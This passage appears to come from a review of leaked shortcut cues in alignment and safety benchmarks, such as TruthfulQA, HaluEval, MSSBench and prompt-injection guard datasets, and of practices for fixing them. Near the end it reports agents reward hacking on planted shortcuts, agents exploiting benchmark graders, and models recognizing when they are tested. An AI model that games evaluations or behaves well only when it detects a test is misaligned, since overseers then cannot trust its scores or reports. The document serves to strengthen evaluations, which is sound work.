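For example, one question is whether water can be turned into wine. One option is "no", and the other three are a plain "yes", a claim that miracles allow it, and a claim that Jesus did it. If either of the last two were right, the plain "yes" would be right too, so neither can be the only right answer. The second rule then picks "no", because the other three options all agree that it can be done.

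Random guessing would get 22.4% of the 256 questions right, and always choosing the odd one out would get 73%. Turner combined the rules in a small decision tree, which checks how many options each rule leaves and guesses among the smaller set. With Turner's own labels, it would score 79.6%, close to the best published result at the time, 80.8%. Turner later found a logical error that may make the 79.6% slightly too high. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules in Turner's place, still without the questions, the tree scored 66.6%.

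### One true answer and one false

TruthfulQA's creators saw a draft of Turner's post and released a new version the same month. Each question now has one true and one false answer, so neither can be the odd one out. They chose false answers that stated the relevant misconception and, where possible, matched the true answer in format and length.

The benchmark's creators also checked whether models had been using the old cues. If the extra options had given useful hints, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, which included them. Instead, nearly all the models scored higher on the new version, and scores on the two versions were closely related. The creators concluded that models did not seem to exploit the cues much and that past results were probably valid. They still recommended switching to the new version in case future models exploited the cues.

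This comparison can rule out heavy use of the cues, but not moderate use, because guessing is easier on the new version, which has only two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 80% on the new version and about 69% on the old one. If the old cues doubled its success rate on the guesses, to 45%, it would score 78% on the old version, still below its 80% on the new one.

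The new version has its own cues to the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It was right on 83% of questions it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. They caution that a model does not necessarily use such shortcuts when it also sees the question.

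The 83% also reflects a mix of shortcuts and factual knowledge. Many of TruthfulQA's answers are full sentences, such as the claim that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system. A model that knows this is true can choose it without seeing the question. To separate style from knowledge, an audit has to use features that carry no information about the facts.

Chandak and colleagues also used the same method to test an earlier repair, GoldenSwag, which is a corrected subset of HellaSwag. Without the context, their model scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

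### Six surface features

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited the two-answer version with six simple features of each answer:

- whether it starts with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "may" or "usually"
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its words are

They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on the 1,580 answers to 790 questions. Both answers to a question were always in the same fold, so the classifier was never tested on one after training on the other. It labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715.

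Most of the signal came from negation. About 25% of the true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592. The true answers average 9.4 words and the false ones 8.6, so the creators largely matched their lengths.

Negation is arguably fair evidence that an answer is correct here, because the questions are about misconceptions and the truth is often that nothing happens or that something doesn't exist. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, negation shouldn't reveal so much about which answer is correct. They have a point, because a model that denied whatever it was asked about would look more truthful than it is.

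To test whether the cue could mislead a model, the researchers built 131 new pairs in which it favors the false answer. The true answer is a short, plain statement, and the false one is longer, hedged and full of negations. One false answer claims that nothing cleanses toxins like fresh juice. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using TruthfulQA's answers as training data, and tested the classifiers on the new pairs. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of the pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned the cue.

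This shows that a model can learn the cue by training on TruthfulQA. It doesn't show that a chatbot uses the cue when it answers TruthfulQA's questions, since a chatbot is given the question and usually hasn't been trained on the answers for this purpose. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for models without such training.

### The pruning loop

Namjoo and colleagues then removed pairs until the six features were nearly useless. Their method, Audit-Prune, resembles the pruning of VSI-Bench but works on pairs of answers. It has these steps:

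1. Train the six-feature classifier on the current pairs.
2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it supports the cues the classifier uses.
3. Delete the pair with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
5. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above the limit. Repeat until no more can return.

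The score in step 2 is

score of a pair = sum of (size of the feature's weight × size of the gap between the two answers)

The sum includes a feature only if its gap between the true and false answers has the same sign as the average gap across the data set. Gaps are measured in standard deviations so that features on different scales are comparable. For example, suppose negation has a weight of 0.8 and word count a weight of 0.1, and true answers usually have more of both. In one pair, the true answer has two standard deviations more negation than the false one but is one standard deviation shorter. Negation adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score, and word count adds nothing because the true answer is usually longer but here is shorter.

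Retraining after each deletion matters. When Namjoo and colleagues scored all the pairs once and deleted them in the resulting order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

The loop kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and later restored. The AUC fell to 0.528 and the accuracy to 52.2%. AFLite, the filter used to build WinoGrande, left an AUC of 0.603 when it kept the same number of pairs. However, this comparison favors Audit-Prune, which directly targets the six features used to measure the result.

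Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining pairs may contain other cues. SNLI had an AUC of only 0.591 in the same audit, despite its large leak.

Training on the smaller, pruned set did make some classifiers harder to fool. On the 131 reversed pairs, five of the nine scored higher by a statistically clear margin than when they trained on the full data. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, while training it on 476 random pairs gave 24.2%. Even 45.0% is below chance, so pruning weakened the cue but did not remove it. None of the nine changed clearly on 131 other pairs written without regard to style.

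The pruning loop kept 78 of 100 pairs in the general "misconceptions" category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as spread across topics, and every category keeps at least one pair. Still, superstitions are a natural subject for a test of popular falsehoods, and with most of those pairs removed, the smaller set measures a somewhat different mix of skills.

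Pruning hardly changed the order of models. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 models on the full and pruned sets, and the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.915, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. For random sets of 476 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.961, and 8% of those sets scored below 0.915, so removing the cue changed the ranking little more than removing pairs at random would. However, the models ranged from a small version of GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B. Almost any reasonable subset will put models that differ so much in ability in a similar order, so this result is weak evidence that pruning would preserve the order of today's leading models.

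### HaluEval and MedHallu

Two benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, or false statements made up by a model, leak more than TruthfulQA. In both, a system has to tell a correct answer from a hallucinated one written by a language model. Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to them:

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Main cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 94.4 | 0.973 | Length |
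| MedHallu | 74.2 | 0.821 | Length and other features |
| TruthfulQA, two answers | 68.9 | 0.715 | Negation |

Namjoo and colleagues audited HaluEval and MedHallu but did not prune either benchmark. In HaluEval's question-answering data, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the features for length and word variety, a classifier's AUC for telling the two apart falls to 0.544. In MedHallu, which covers medical questions, word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, so other features add a good deal.

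Turner and Kurzeja had already warned people not to use HaluEval. They report that calling every answer over 27 characters a hallucination would be right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. GPT-3.5 evidently made little use of length, or it would have scored much higher. But a hallucination detector trained on this data would probably learn to flag long answers.

The flaw also carried over to HaluBench, a later benchmark that took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval with their labels unchanged. On those items, the six features give an AUC of 0.971.

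Hiding the answer and keeping the question can also reveal a leak. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that the type of question can help predict whether a model will hallucinate.

### Photographs over 640 pixels

Other benchmarks test whether a model notices danger in a picture. For example, a user might ask for the best camera settings to photograph moving trains. The request is harmless if the picture shows a rail yard from above, but dangerous if it shows that the user is standing on the track. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six of these benchmarks in November 2026.

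The chat part of MSSBench has 600 pairs of photographs. Both photographs in a pair come with the same request, but one shows a safe scene and the other an unsafe one. As with the paired images in visual question answering, no rule that uses only the request can beat 50%. But a rule that uses only image size, "unsafe if the longer side is over 640 pixels", labels 82.3% of the 1,200 photographs correctly.

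The cause is that the benchmark's makers took the safe photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, and found the unsafe ones on the web. Only 42 of the 600 safe photographs are over 640 pixels, compared with 430 of the 600 unsafe ones. The zeros in the 2017 replay data had a similar cause.

Barrios and Barrios asked seven commercial models to label each case safe or unsafe. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent on all 1,200 cases and on a corrected set of 88 pairs.

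| Model or rule | All cases | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Size rule | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8 | 66.5 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the size rule. Muse Spark and DeepSeek were statistically tied with it, and the other four did worse. MSSBench's published results use different scores, which come from grading free-form answers.

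The models show little sign of using size. A model that did would make more mistakes on large safe photographs and small unsafe ones, where the rule fails. Barrios and Barrios checked the five commercial models other than the two Claude models, and none was clearly less accurate in those cases. The five models were 7 to 14 points more accurate on small unsafe photographs than on other unsafe ones.

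Barrios and Barrios also put every photograph into a frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and retested four smaller open models, including the two that had been best at ranking unsafe scenes above safe ones. The AUC of those two barely changed, falling from 0.859 to 0.846 for Qwen3.5-2B and from 0.860 to 0.853 for LFM2.5-VL-3B. Although the cue is strong, these models' scores hardly depend on it. It would matter more for a model trained on similar data.

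### A corrected set of 88 pairs

To build the corrected set, Barrios and Barrios first kept the 142 pairs in which the photographs' longer sides were within 20% of each other. They then trained a classifier on properties of the image files, such as width, height, file size and compression quality, and dropped pairs in which it clearly favored the unsafe photograph. That left 88 pairs, or 15% of the original 600.

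This file classifier had an AUC of 0.879 on the full data and 0.427 on the 88 pairs. The second figure was bound to be low, because Barrios and Barrios had chosen pairs on which the classifier failed. They therefore retrained it within the set, where it reached 0.597, which suggests that a weak cue remains. Photographs from COCO and from the web may also differ in style, which file properties wouldn't capture.

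The ranking of models changed more than it did on TruthfulQA. For 14 open models, the rank correlation between the full data and the corrected set was 0.71, and Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 13th to 5th. Among the commercial models, Qwen3.8-Flash rose from 5th to 2nd.

These results do not establish that the size cue distorted the original ranking. The corrected set has only 176 photographs, and Barrios and Barrios could not rule out chance as the explanation for differences of up to 4.5 points between five of the commercial models. The two best open models also barely changed when the size cue was removed but all the photographs were kept. Comparing the corrected set with random sets of 88 pairs, as Namjoo and colleagues did for TruthfulQA, would show how much of the change in ranking comes from using fewer items.

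### The Benchmark Card

Barrios and Barrios propose that every benchmark of this kind come with a "Benchmark Card" that records how much of the label comes from something other than the scene. The table shows the card's seven fields with their values for MSSBench's chat data.

| Field | What it records | MSSBench chat |
|---|---|---|
| File only | How well the image file's properties predict the label | 82.3% accuracy from size |
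| Request only | How well models rank cases with the image removed | AUC 0.500 |
| File leakage | Whether image size, source or a division of the items gives the label away | Yes, image size |
| Situation share | How much of the variation in a model's scores depends on the situation and not the label | 0.27 out of 1 |
| Ranking against labeling | How many models rank a pair correctly more often than they label its scenes correctly | 12 of 14 |
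| Sensitivity to the share of unsafe cases | How much of the loss from a badly placed cutoff an automatic correction recovers | 66% when half the cases are unsafe, 31% when a tenth are |
| Controlled subset | Whether a version without the measured cues exists | 88 pairs |

The field on ranking and labeling covers another reason a score can mislead. Qwen3.5-2B gave the trackside photograph a 26.9% chance of being unsafe and the rail yard 8.5%, but it labeled both safe because neither figure reached 50%. Across all 600 pairs, it rated the unsafe scene as riskier in 88.0% but labeled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. A low score on this benchmark can therefore come from a badly placed cutoff as well as from a failure to distinguish unsafe scenes from safe ones.

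Even correct safety labels are a poor guide to whether a model will warn a user. Barrios and Barrios had the two best-ranking open models answer the requests for 150 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes, without mentioning safety, and used three other models to judge whether each answer warned of a risk. Qwen3.5-2B gave a warning for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B did so for about a quarter of each. Yet when asked for safety labels, both models had rated the unsafe scene as riskier in at least 92% of these pairs.

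### Five benchmarks without the file leak

Image files revealed little about the label in the other five benchmarks. (Barrios and Barrios merged two small ones, MOSSBench and SIUO, and counted them as one.) But the request often predicted the label even when the image was hidden. The table gives the accuracy of the best size rule and the AUC of the best of 14 open models given only the request.

| Benchmark | Size rule (%) | Request only, AUC |
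|---|---|---|
| MSSBench, household robot tasks | 51.3 | 0.718 |
| VSCBench | 51.3 | 0.500 |
| ASIMOV | 52.8 | 0.758 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO | 58.2 | 0.760 |
| HoliSafe | 56.1 | 0.914 |

In HoliSafe, the two cases in a pair share one photograph and differ only in the request. This design tests visual reasoning only if a model needs the photograph to see why one request is dangerous, but seven of the 14 models ranked the cases better without the photograph than with it. Barrios and Barrios conclude that HoliSafe scores should not count as evidence of visual reasoning. The requests may still be a fair test of whether a model recognizes a dangerous request.

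The robot tasks in MSSBench allow a more direct test, because the two requests are identical in 150 of their 380 pairs. The models' average AUC was 0.548 on those pairs, compared with 0.639 on all the robot tasks, so most of their margin above chance apparently came from the wording of the requests. The models' ranking on the identical pairs had a correlation of only 0.56 with their ranking on the full set, but every model scored so close to chance on those pairs that much of the order was luck.

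In the merged MOSSBench and SIUO data, the group an item belongs to determines its label. All 300 items in one group of MOSSBench are safe, while the other 244 MOSSBench items and all 167 SIUO items are unsafe. A model isn't told an item's group, but it can pick up differences in how each group's makers chose pictures or phrased requests. Of the 14 models, 13 rated the unsafe SIUO items as less risky than the unsafe MOSSBench items, so an item's source affects the scores.

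VSCBench did best in the audit. Its safe and unsafe photographs share the same request, so a model can't tell them apart from the request alone, and the audit found no useful cue in the files.

### Holding out whole data sets of malicious prompts

Other benchmarks test guards, the programs that screen what goes into an AI system or what it tries to do. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* that simple cues can predict the labels in public data used to evaluate guards for AI agents.

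*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied guards that detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Developers usually combine many data sets to train and test such guards. Fomin combined 18, with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

Many of these data sets contain only one kind of prompt. After Fomin merged two closely related data sets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five, including the Enron collection of business emails, were entirely harmless. A guard that identifies a prompt's source can therefore often label the prompt correctly without detecting an attack.

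Fomin tested how easy it is to recognize which data set a prompt came from. The guards in this study are simple classifiers that take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. A similar classifier trained to identify the data set was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a larger number of more interpretable parts. Always guessing the largest data set would be right about 14% of the time.

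Fomin then tested the guards in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, prompts from every data set appear in both training and testing. In the stricter test, Fomin left one whole data set out of training, tested the guard on it, and repeated this for each data set. The table gives the AUC for guards built on four language models.

| Language model | Ordinary test | Whole data sets held out |
|---|---|---|
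| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The drop was about 8 to 17 points and varied greatly between data sets. The Llama-based guard's accuracy on one collection of attacks, mosscap, fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when no mosscap prompts were in the training data. On another, safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

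The ordinary test clearly exaggerates how well these guards would handle prompts from a new source. It is less clear whether they fail because they learned to recognize data sets. A new data set also brings new kinds of attack, which would be harder even for a guard that used no shortcuts. Accuracy also dropped on data sets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, where the source alone doesn't determine the label.

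Fomin's own experiments don't settle the question. For 14 of the 50 autoencoder features with the most weight in the Llama guard, much of that weight came from a particular data set. Removing all 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. The guard may have had other features that carried the same information.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the data set. This lowered the guard's average accuracy on new data sets by 1.75 points, although it should have raised it if the directions had been pure shortcuts. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one data set and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect on the average. Information about the source of a prompt seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack, which makes this cue harder to remove than the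 size of a photograph.

The choice of test also affects which guard looks best. The guard built on Llama comes last in the ordinary test by a tiny margin, but second when whole data sets are held out, well ahead of both Qwen guards.

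## Practices alignment benchmark maintainers could adopt

Outsiders found the cues in TruthfulQA and MSSBench after both benchmarks were in use. Six practices, most borrowed from older contests, could help maintainers catch such cues earlier or limit the damage. Some work poorly for tests of AI agents, and for models that can tell they are being tested.

### An audit before release

This audit combines a partial-input baseline with a classifier trained on simple features such as length, negation or file size. It catches any cue that either can learn. Brown and colleagues stress that such a probe audits the data, not a model, and recommend running it before release. Maintainers can then delete or rewrite the flagged items, or rebalance the data.

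Such an audit takes little effort. Namjoo and colleagues tested their six text features on 14 benchmarks, and the AUC ranged from 0.509 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to 0.973 on HaluEval. But they designed the features with TruthfulQA in mind, and their lists of negations and hedges work only in English, so other benchmarks need their own features. An audit of the answers alone also misses cues that combine question and answer.

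TruthfulQA matched the length of its answers, but a feature audit would also have shown that negation leaked information about the correct answer.

### How many items an audit needs

Suppose a classifier that never sees the questions picks the right answer to 60% of two-choice items. Guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of sqrt(0.25/n) for n items. The distance from chance, in standard errors, is

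z = (0.60 − 0.50) / sqrt(0.25/n)

With 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 points and z is 4.5, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. With 88 items, the standard error is 5.3 points and z is 1.9, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. A small benchmark can therefore pass the audit despite a real leak. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, an audit of 88 items will detect the leak slightly less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 190 items, or about 780 if the true accuracy is only 55%.

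Maintainers of small benchmarks should report a confidence interval with the AUC, as Namjoo and colleagues do. They checked the 51 pairs that their pruned version of TruthfulQA shares with tinyTruthfulQA, a short version of about 100 questions. The AUC was 0.485, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the 95% interval ran from 0.393 to 0.591, which is too wide to rule out remaining cues. tinyTruthfulQA as a whole had an AUC of 0.702, close to the full benchmark's 0.715, so shortening the benchmark to save money didn't remove its cues.

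Large benchmarks have the opposite problem, because even a trivial leak can be statistically significant. The pruned set of 476 pairs had an AUC of only 0.528, yet a test that randomly swapped the labels within pairs gave a p-value of 0.048. The size of a leak therefore matters more than its significance.

Pruning also makes scores less precise. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so cutting TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 raises it by a factor of sqrt(790/476), or 1.29. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error grows from 1.4 percentage points to 1.8. With 88 items, it would be 4.3.

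### Matched pairs

Pairing items that share one part but have different labels defeats every rule that uses only the shared part. VSCBench and MSSBench's chat data already pair a safe and an unsafe photograph under one request, but in MSSBench the size of the photographs revealed the label. Maintainers should therefore use a single source for the part that differs and audit it separately. The main difficulty is finding or writing the second item, which is not always possible, as work on the paired visual questions showed.

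Barrios and Barrios also use pairs to explain why models often rank two scenes correctly but label them badly. Let R be the share of pairs in which the model rates the unsafe scene as riskier, A its ordinary accuracy, and A* its accuracy with the best single cutoff. Then

R − A = (A* − A) + (AUC − A*) + (R − AUC)

The first term is the loss from a badly placed cutoff. The second arises because the scores of safe and unsafe scenes overlap, so no single cutoff separates them. The third is ability that appears only when scenes are compared within a pair. For example, a model might rate every kitchen as riskier than every park but still pick the more dangerous of two kitchens. In MSSBench's chat data, the median values for 14 models were 4.1, 5.5 and 3.4 points. In VSCBench they were 1.7, 6.2 and 5.7, so moving the cutoff would help less there.

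### A hidden subset without the cue

After an audit finds a cue, maintainers can test whether models use it by adding a hidden subset that lacks the cue. The ASVspoof organizers did this in 2021 by mixing in recordings without silence. MSSBench's maintainers could include unannounced copies of some photographs at a standard size and compare scores on the copies with scores on the originals.

The subset has to be fairly large. If a model is right 80% of the time, the difference between its scores on 200 altered items and 200 other items has a standard error of sqrt(2 × 0.16/200), or 4 points, so a drop of less than about 8 points could be luck. Testing the model on the same items with and without the cue is usually more precise.

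The method requires someone to keep the items secret and score every system, so it suits a contest better than a downloadable data set. It fails if the organizers suspect the wrong cue, or if removing the cue damages the item in other ways. The nearest equivalents for alignment benchmarks are the corrected set for MSSBench and the 131 reversed pairs for TruthfulQA. Both are public, so developers could tune their models to them.

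### An invited round of attackers

Attackers can find flaws that no checklist includes, and AI agents now make it much easier to organize attacks on a benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, look for eight kinds of flaw, and score as high as possible without doing the tasks. On ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, BenchJack reported 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine.

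A second agent then patched each benchmark. Almost all of the original attacks stopped working, but new attacks succeeded on most of the patched versions. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On those four benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in security to the benchmarks' original designs. The benchmarks that stayed secure had features such as strong separation between the agent and the grader. When the agent and grader shared an environment, patches were easy to get around. Attackers are therefore most useful to maintainers before the design is final.

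Maintainers may want to repeat their review of a benchmark as models improve, because one round doesn't find every flaw. Reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, and had an AI agent try to cheat on it. In the later blog post *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor had Claude Opus 4.5, which did not exist when the benchmark was built, rate how well the checks covered each task. It gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower out of 5. jonathanpgabor reviewed those tasks and judged two to be false alarms, but lacked the expertise to assess another three.

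None of the ten benchmarks BenchJack attacked tests honesty or safety. TruthfulQA tried out questions on GPT-3, but not to find ways to score well without knowing the answers.

### Numbered versions and old scores

Maintainers could number each version of a benchmark so that readers know which data produced a score, and put a notice on the old version explaining why users should switch. TruthfulQA's creators recommended such a switch in 2025. This practice doesn't detect flaws, and it fails if users ignore the notice.

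jonathanpgabor argues for frequent small fixes, such as a version 2.1 that changes only the flawed tasks, so that only those need rerunning. A benchmark maintainer who commented on the post objected that companies withdraw old models, that agent tests are slow to run, and that a benchmark that keeps changing can't compare results over time.

The objection is weaker for small repairs. If a fix changes 10 of 500 items, no old score can move by more than two points. If the fix only deletes items, maintainers can recompute every old score from saved answers without rerunning any models. Namjoo and colleagues made this possible by releasing their models' predictions for each item.

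### Public credit for reported flaws

Crediting people who report flaws takes little effort and can bring in reports of any kind of flaw. The quick repair of TruthfulQA after Alex Turner criticized it is an example of cooperation, though not necessarily of formal credit. Credit may be too weak an incentive for researchers who could publish a paper about the flaw instead, so maintainers could also offer co-authorship of the next version.

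Reports of flaws help only if the fixes reach the files people use. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, users can submit inputs that break accepted solutions, and the site adds those inputs to its tests. LiveCodeBench Pro took many of its problems from Codeforces, but jonathanpgabor found that the benchmark's public version had different tests from the site's, which let some wrong solutions pass.

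### Cues that models were never trained on

Models learned most of the older shortcuts from a benchmark's own training examples. Developers rarely train today's general models on such examples, and many benchmarks don't have any. A benchmark can therefore contain a cue that models mostly don't use, such as image size in MSSBench.

Agents can discover shortcuts while they work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in made-up machine learning tasks and tested seven leading agents. It classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended work. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognized as invalid.

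*BAITBENCH* treats its rate as a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they are available, which is doubtful because planted shortcuts may be easier to notice than accidental ones. Still, maintainers of agent benchmarks should worry more about flaws a model can spot in a single task, such as an exposed answer file, than about patterns it needs many examples to learn, such as true answers tending to contain negations.

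### Shortcuts in the grader

Benchmarks that ask a model to write its own answer or carry out a task have no answer options that could contain a cue, but they can have shortcuts in the grading, which is done by a program or another model. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten agent benchmarks. In seven, a passing grade did not reliably mean that the agent had succeeded. Seven also had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it.

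| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some impossible tasks count as passed if nothing changes | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can reach the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
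| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35% on the same airline tasks. The do-nothing agent is the closest equivalent of a hypothesis-only baseline and costs almost nothing to run. At least seven of the ten benchmarks reported no result for such a trivial agent.

Safety tests especially need a do-nothing agent as a baseline, because a test that counts only harmful actions would give that agent a perfect score. Maintainers could pair each harmful task with a harmless one that looks almost the same and that the agent has to complete. The do-nothing agent would then pass only half the tasks.

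Maintainers who use an AI judge need to audit it too. WebArena's judge, for example, accepted an empty reply as correct when the expected answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that a judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people.

### Models that recognize a test

An artificial-looking test gives a model another kind of cue, a sign that it is being tested rather than a hint about the answer. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would get a good safety score but behave worse in real use.

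*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use. It uses 413 transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use, mostly coding sessions and chats. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model from a list of 20. The transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test.

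Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. All three companies have released stronger models since.

The benchmarks included tests of honesty (MASK), harmful use of tools (AgentHarm) and resistance to jailbreaks (StrongREJECT), and Petri, in which one AI model audits another. Petri's transcripts were the hardest to recognize as tests of the 13 benchmarks compared in detail, but Claude Opus 4.6 still identified 78% to 96% of them, depending on the question, and GPT-5.4 identified 38% to 90%. These rates need a baseline, because models also mistake real use for a test. In a separate experiment with two questions, real coding sessions scored about 0.5 on average.

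The data also has artifacts. Chats make up 76.3% of the test transcripts and 56.5% of the real ones, so classifying every chat as a test and everything else as real gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.763 − 0.565)/2, or about 0.60. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript also explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, in an experiment where Li and colleagues say it should have explained none. Their proposed partial correction raised the AUCs of six leading models by 0.03 to 0.07.

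Asking a model directly whether it is being tested also shows only whether it can recognize a test. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what the model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. They did not measure whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, though they cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its behavior on safety tests.

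Maintainers can check tasks for sentences that reveal a test, which are easy to delete. For example, one task in GDPval, a benchmark of office work, tells the model that its final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 treated the task as ordinary business.

Measuring how recognizable a benchmark is takes little work once its transcripts exist. Li and colleagues asked all 20 questions about a fifth of the transcripts and at most the five best questions about the rest. That averages at most 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 calls per transcript, or 4,000 for 500 transcripts.

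Matched pairs don't solve this problem, because both items can look equally artificial. A hidden subset might help if it contained more realistic versions of the same tasks and maintainers compared the model's behavior on both versions.

### Public and private test sets

Secrecy keeps models from training on a benchmark's answers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems and none of the ten recent ones. They recommend keeping the questions, answers and scoring rules private, while publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works much like this.

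Private benchmarks have drawbacks. Testing a commercial model usually means sending it the questions, which its developer may log. The owner of a private benchmark may also sell services to the companies it ranks, and Truong and colleagues warn that this could influence the test.

Keeping benchmark items secret also makes shortcuts harder to find. Participants and outsiders were often the first to report a flaw, and they usually needed to see the items to find it. For example, a public description of MSSBench's design would not have revealed the difference in image size.

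A compromise is to publish a random sample of the items and keep the rest private. Both parts come from the same process, so a cue that is common in the private items should also be common in the sample, where outsiders can look for it. By the arithmetic above, the sample should have at least 190 two-choice items, and more if maintainers want to detect weaker leaks. The private part can also contain the hidden subset.

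*CapBencher* describes a way to publish every question without giving away the full answers. Maintainers write several correct answers to each question and publish one of them, chosen at random, as the official answer. With two correct answers per question, even a perfect model should average only 50%. On 500 questions, a score of 55% would be 2.2 standard errors above that ceiling, which would suggest that the model has seen the official answers. The method can detect leaked answers but doesn't replace an artifact audit, because a cue shared by both correct answers would help a model without raising its score above 50%.

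### What existing checklists require

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, including a clear definition of the skill being tested and a named contact person. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, covers an agent benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. The Agent-Eval Checklist, by Wang and colleagues, has 30 yes-or-no questions, mostly about security. The table compares these three with the Benchmark Card that Barrios and Barrios proposed for tests of visual safety.

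| Practice | BetterBench | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist | Benchmark Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before release | Only the score for random guessing | Partly: results for trivial agents | Partly: checks on scoring and grading | Yes, though not necessarily before release |
| Matched pairs | No | No | No | Not required, but one field uses them |
| Hidden subset without the cue | No | Only protection against contamination, such as a private test set | No | Records a public one if it exists |
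| Invited attackers | No | Partly: AI judges should resist manipulation | Yes: adversarial tests before release | No |
| Numbered versions and a notice | Only a notice when a benchmark is retired | Partly: a plan for updates | No | No |
| Credit for reports | Only a feedback channel and a contact | No | No | No |

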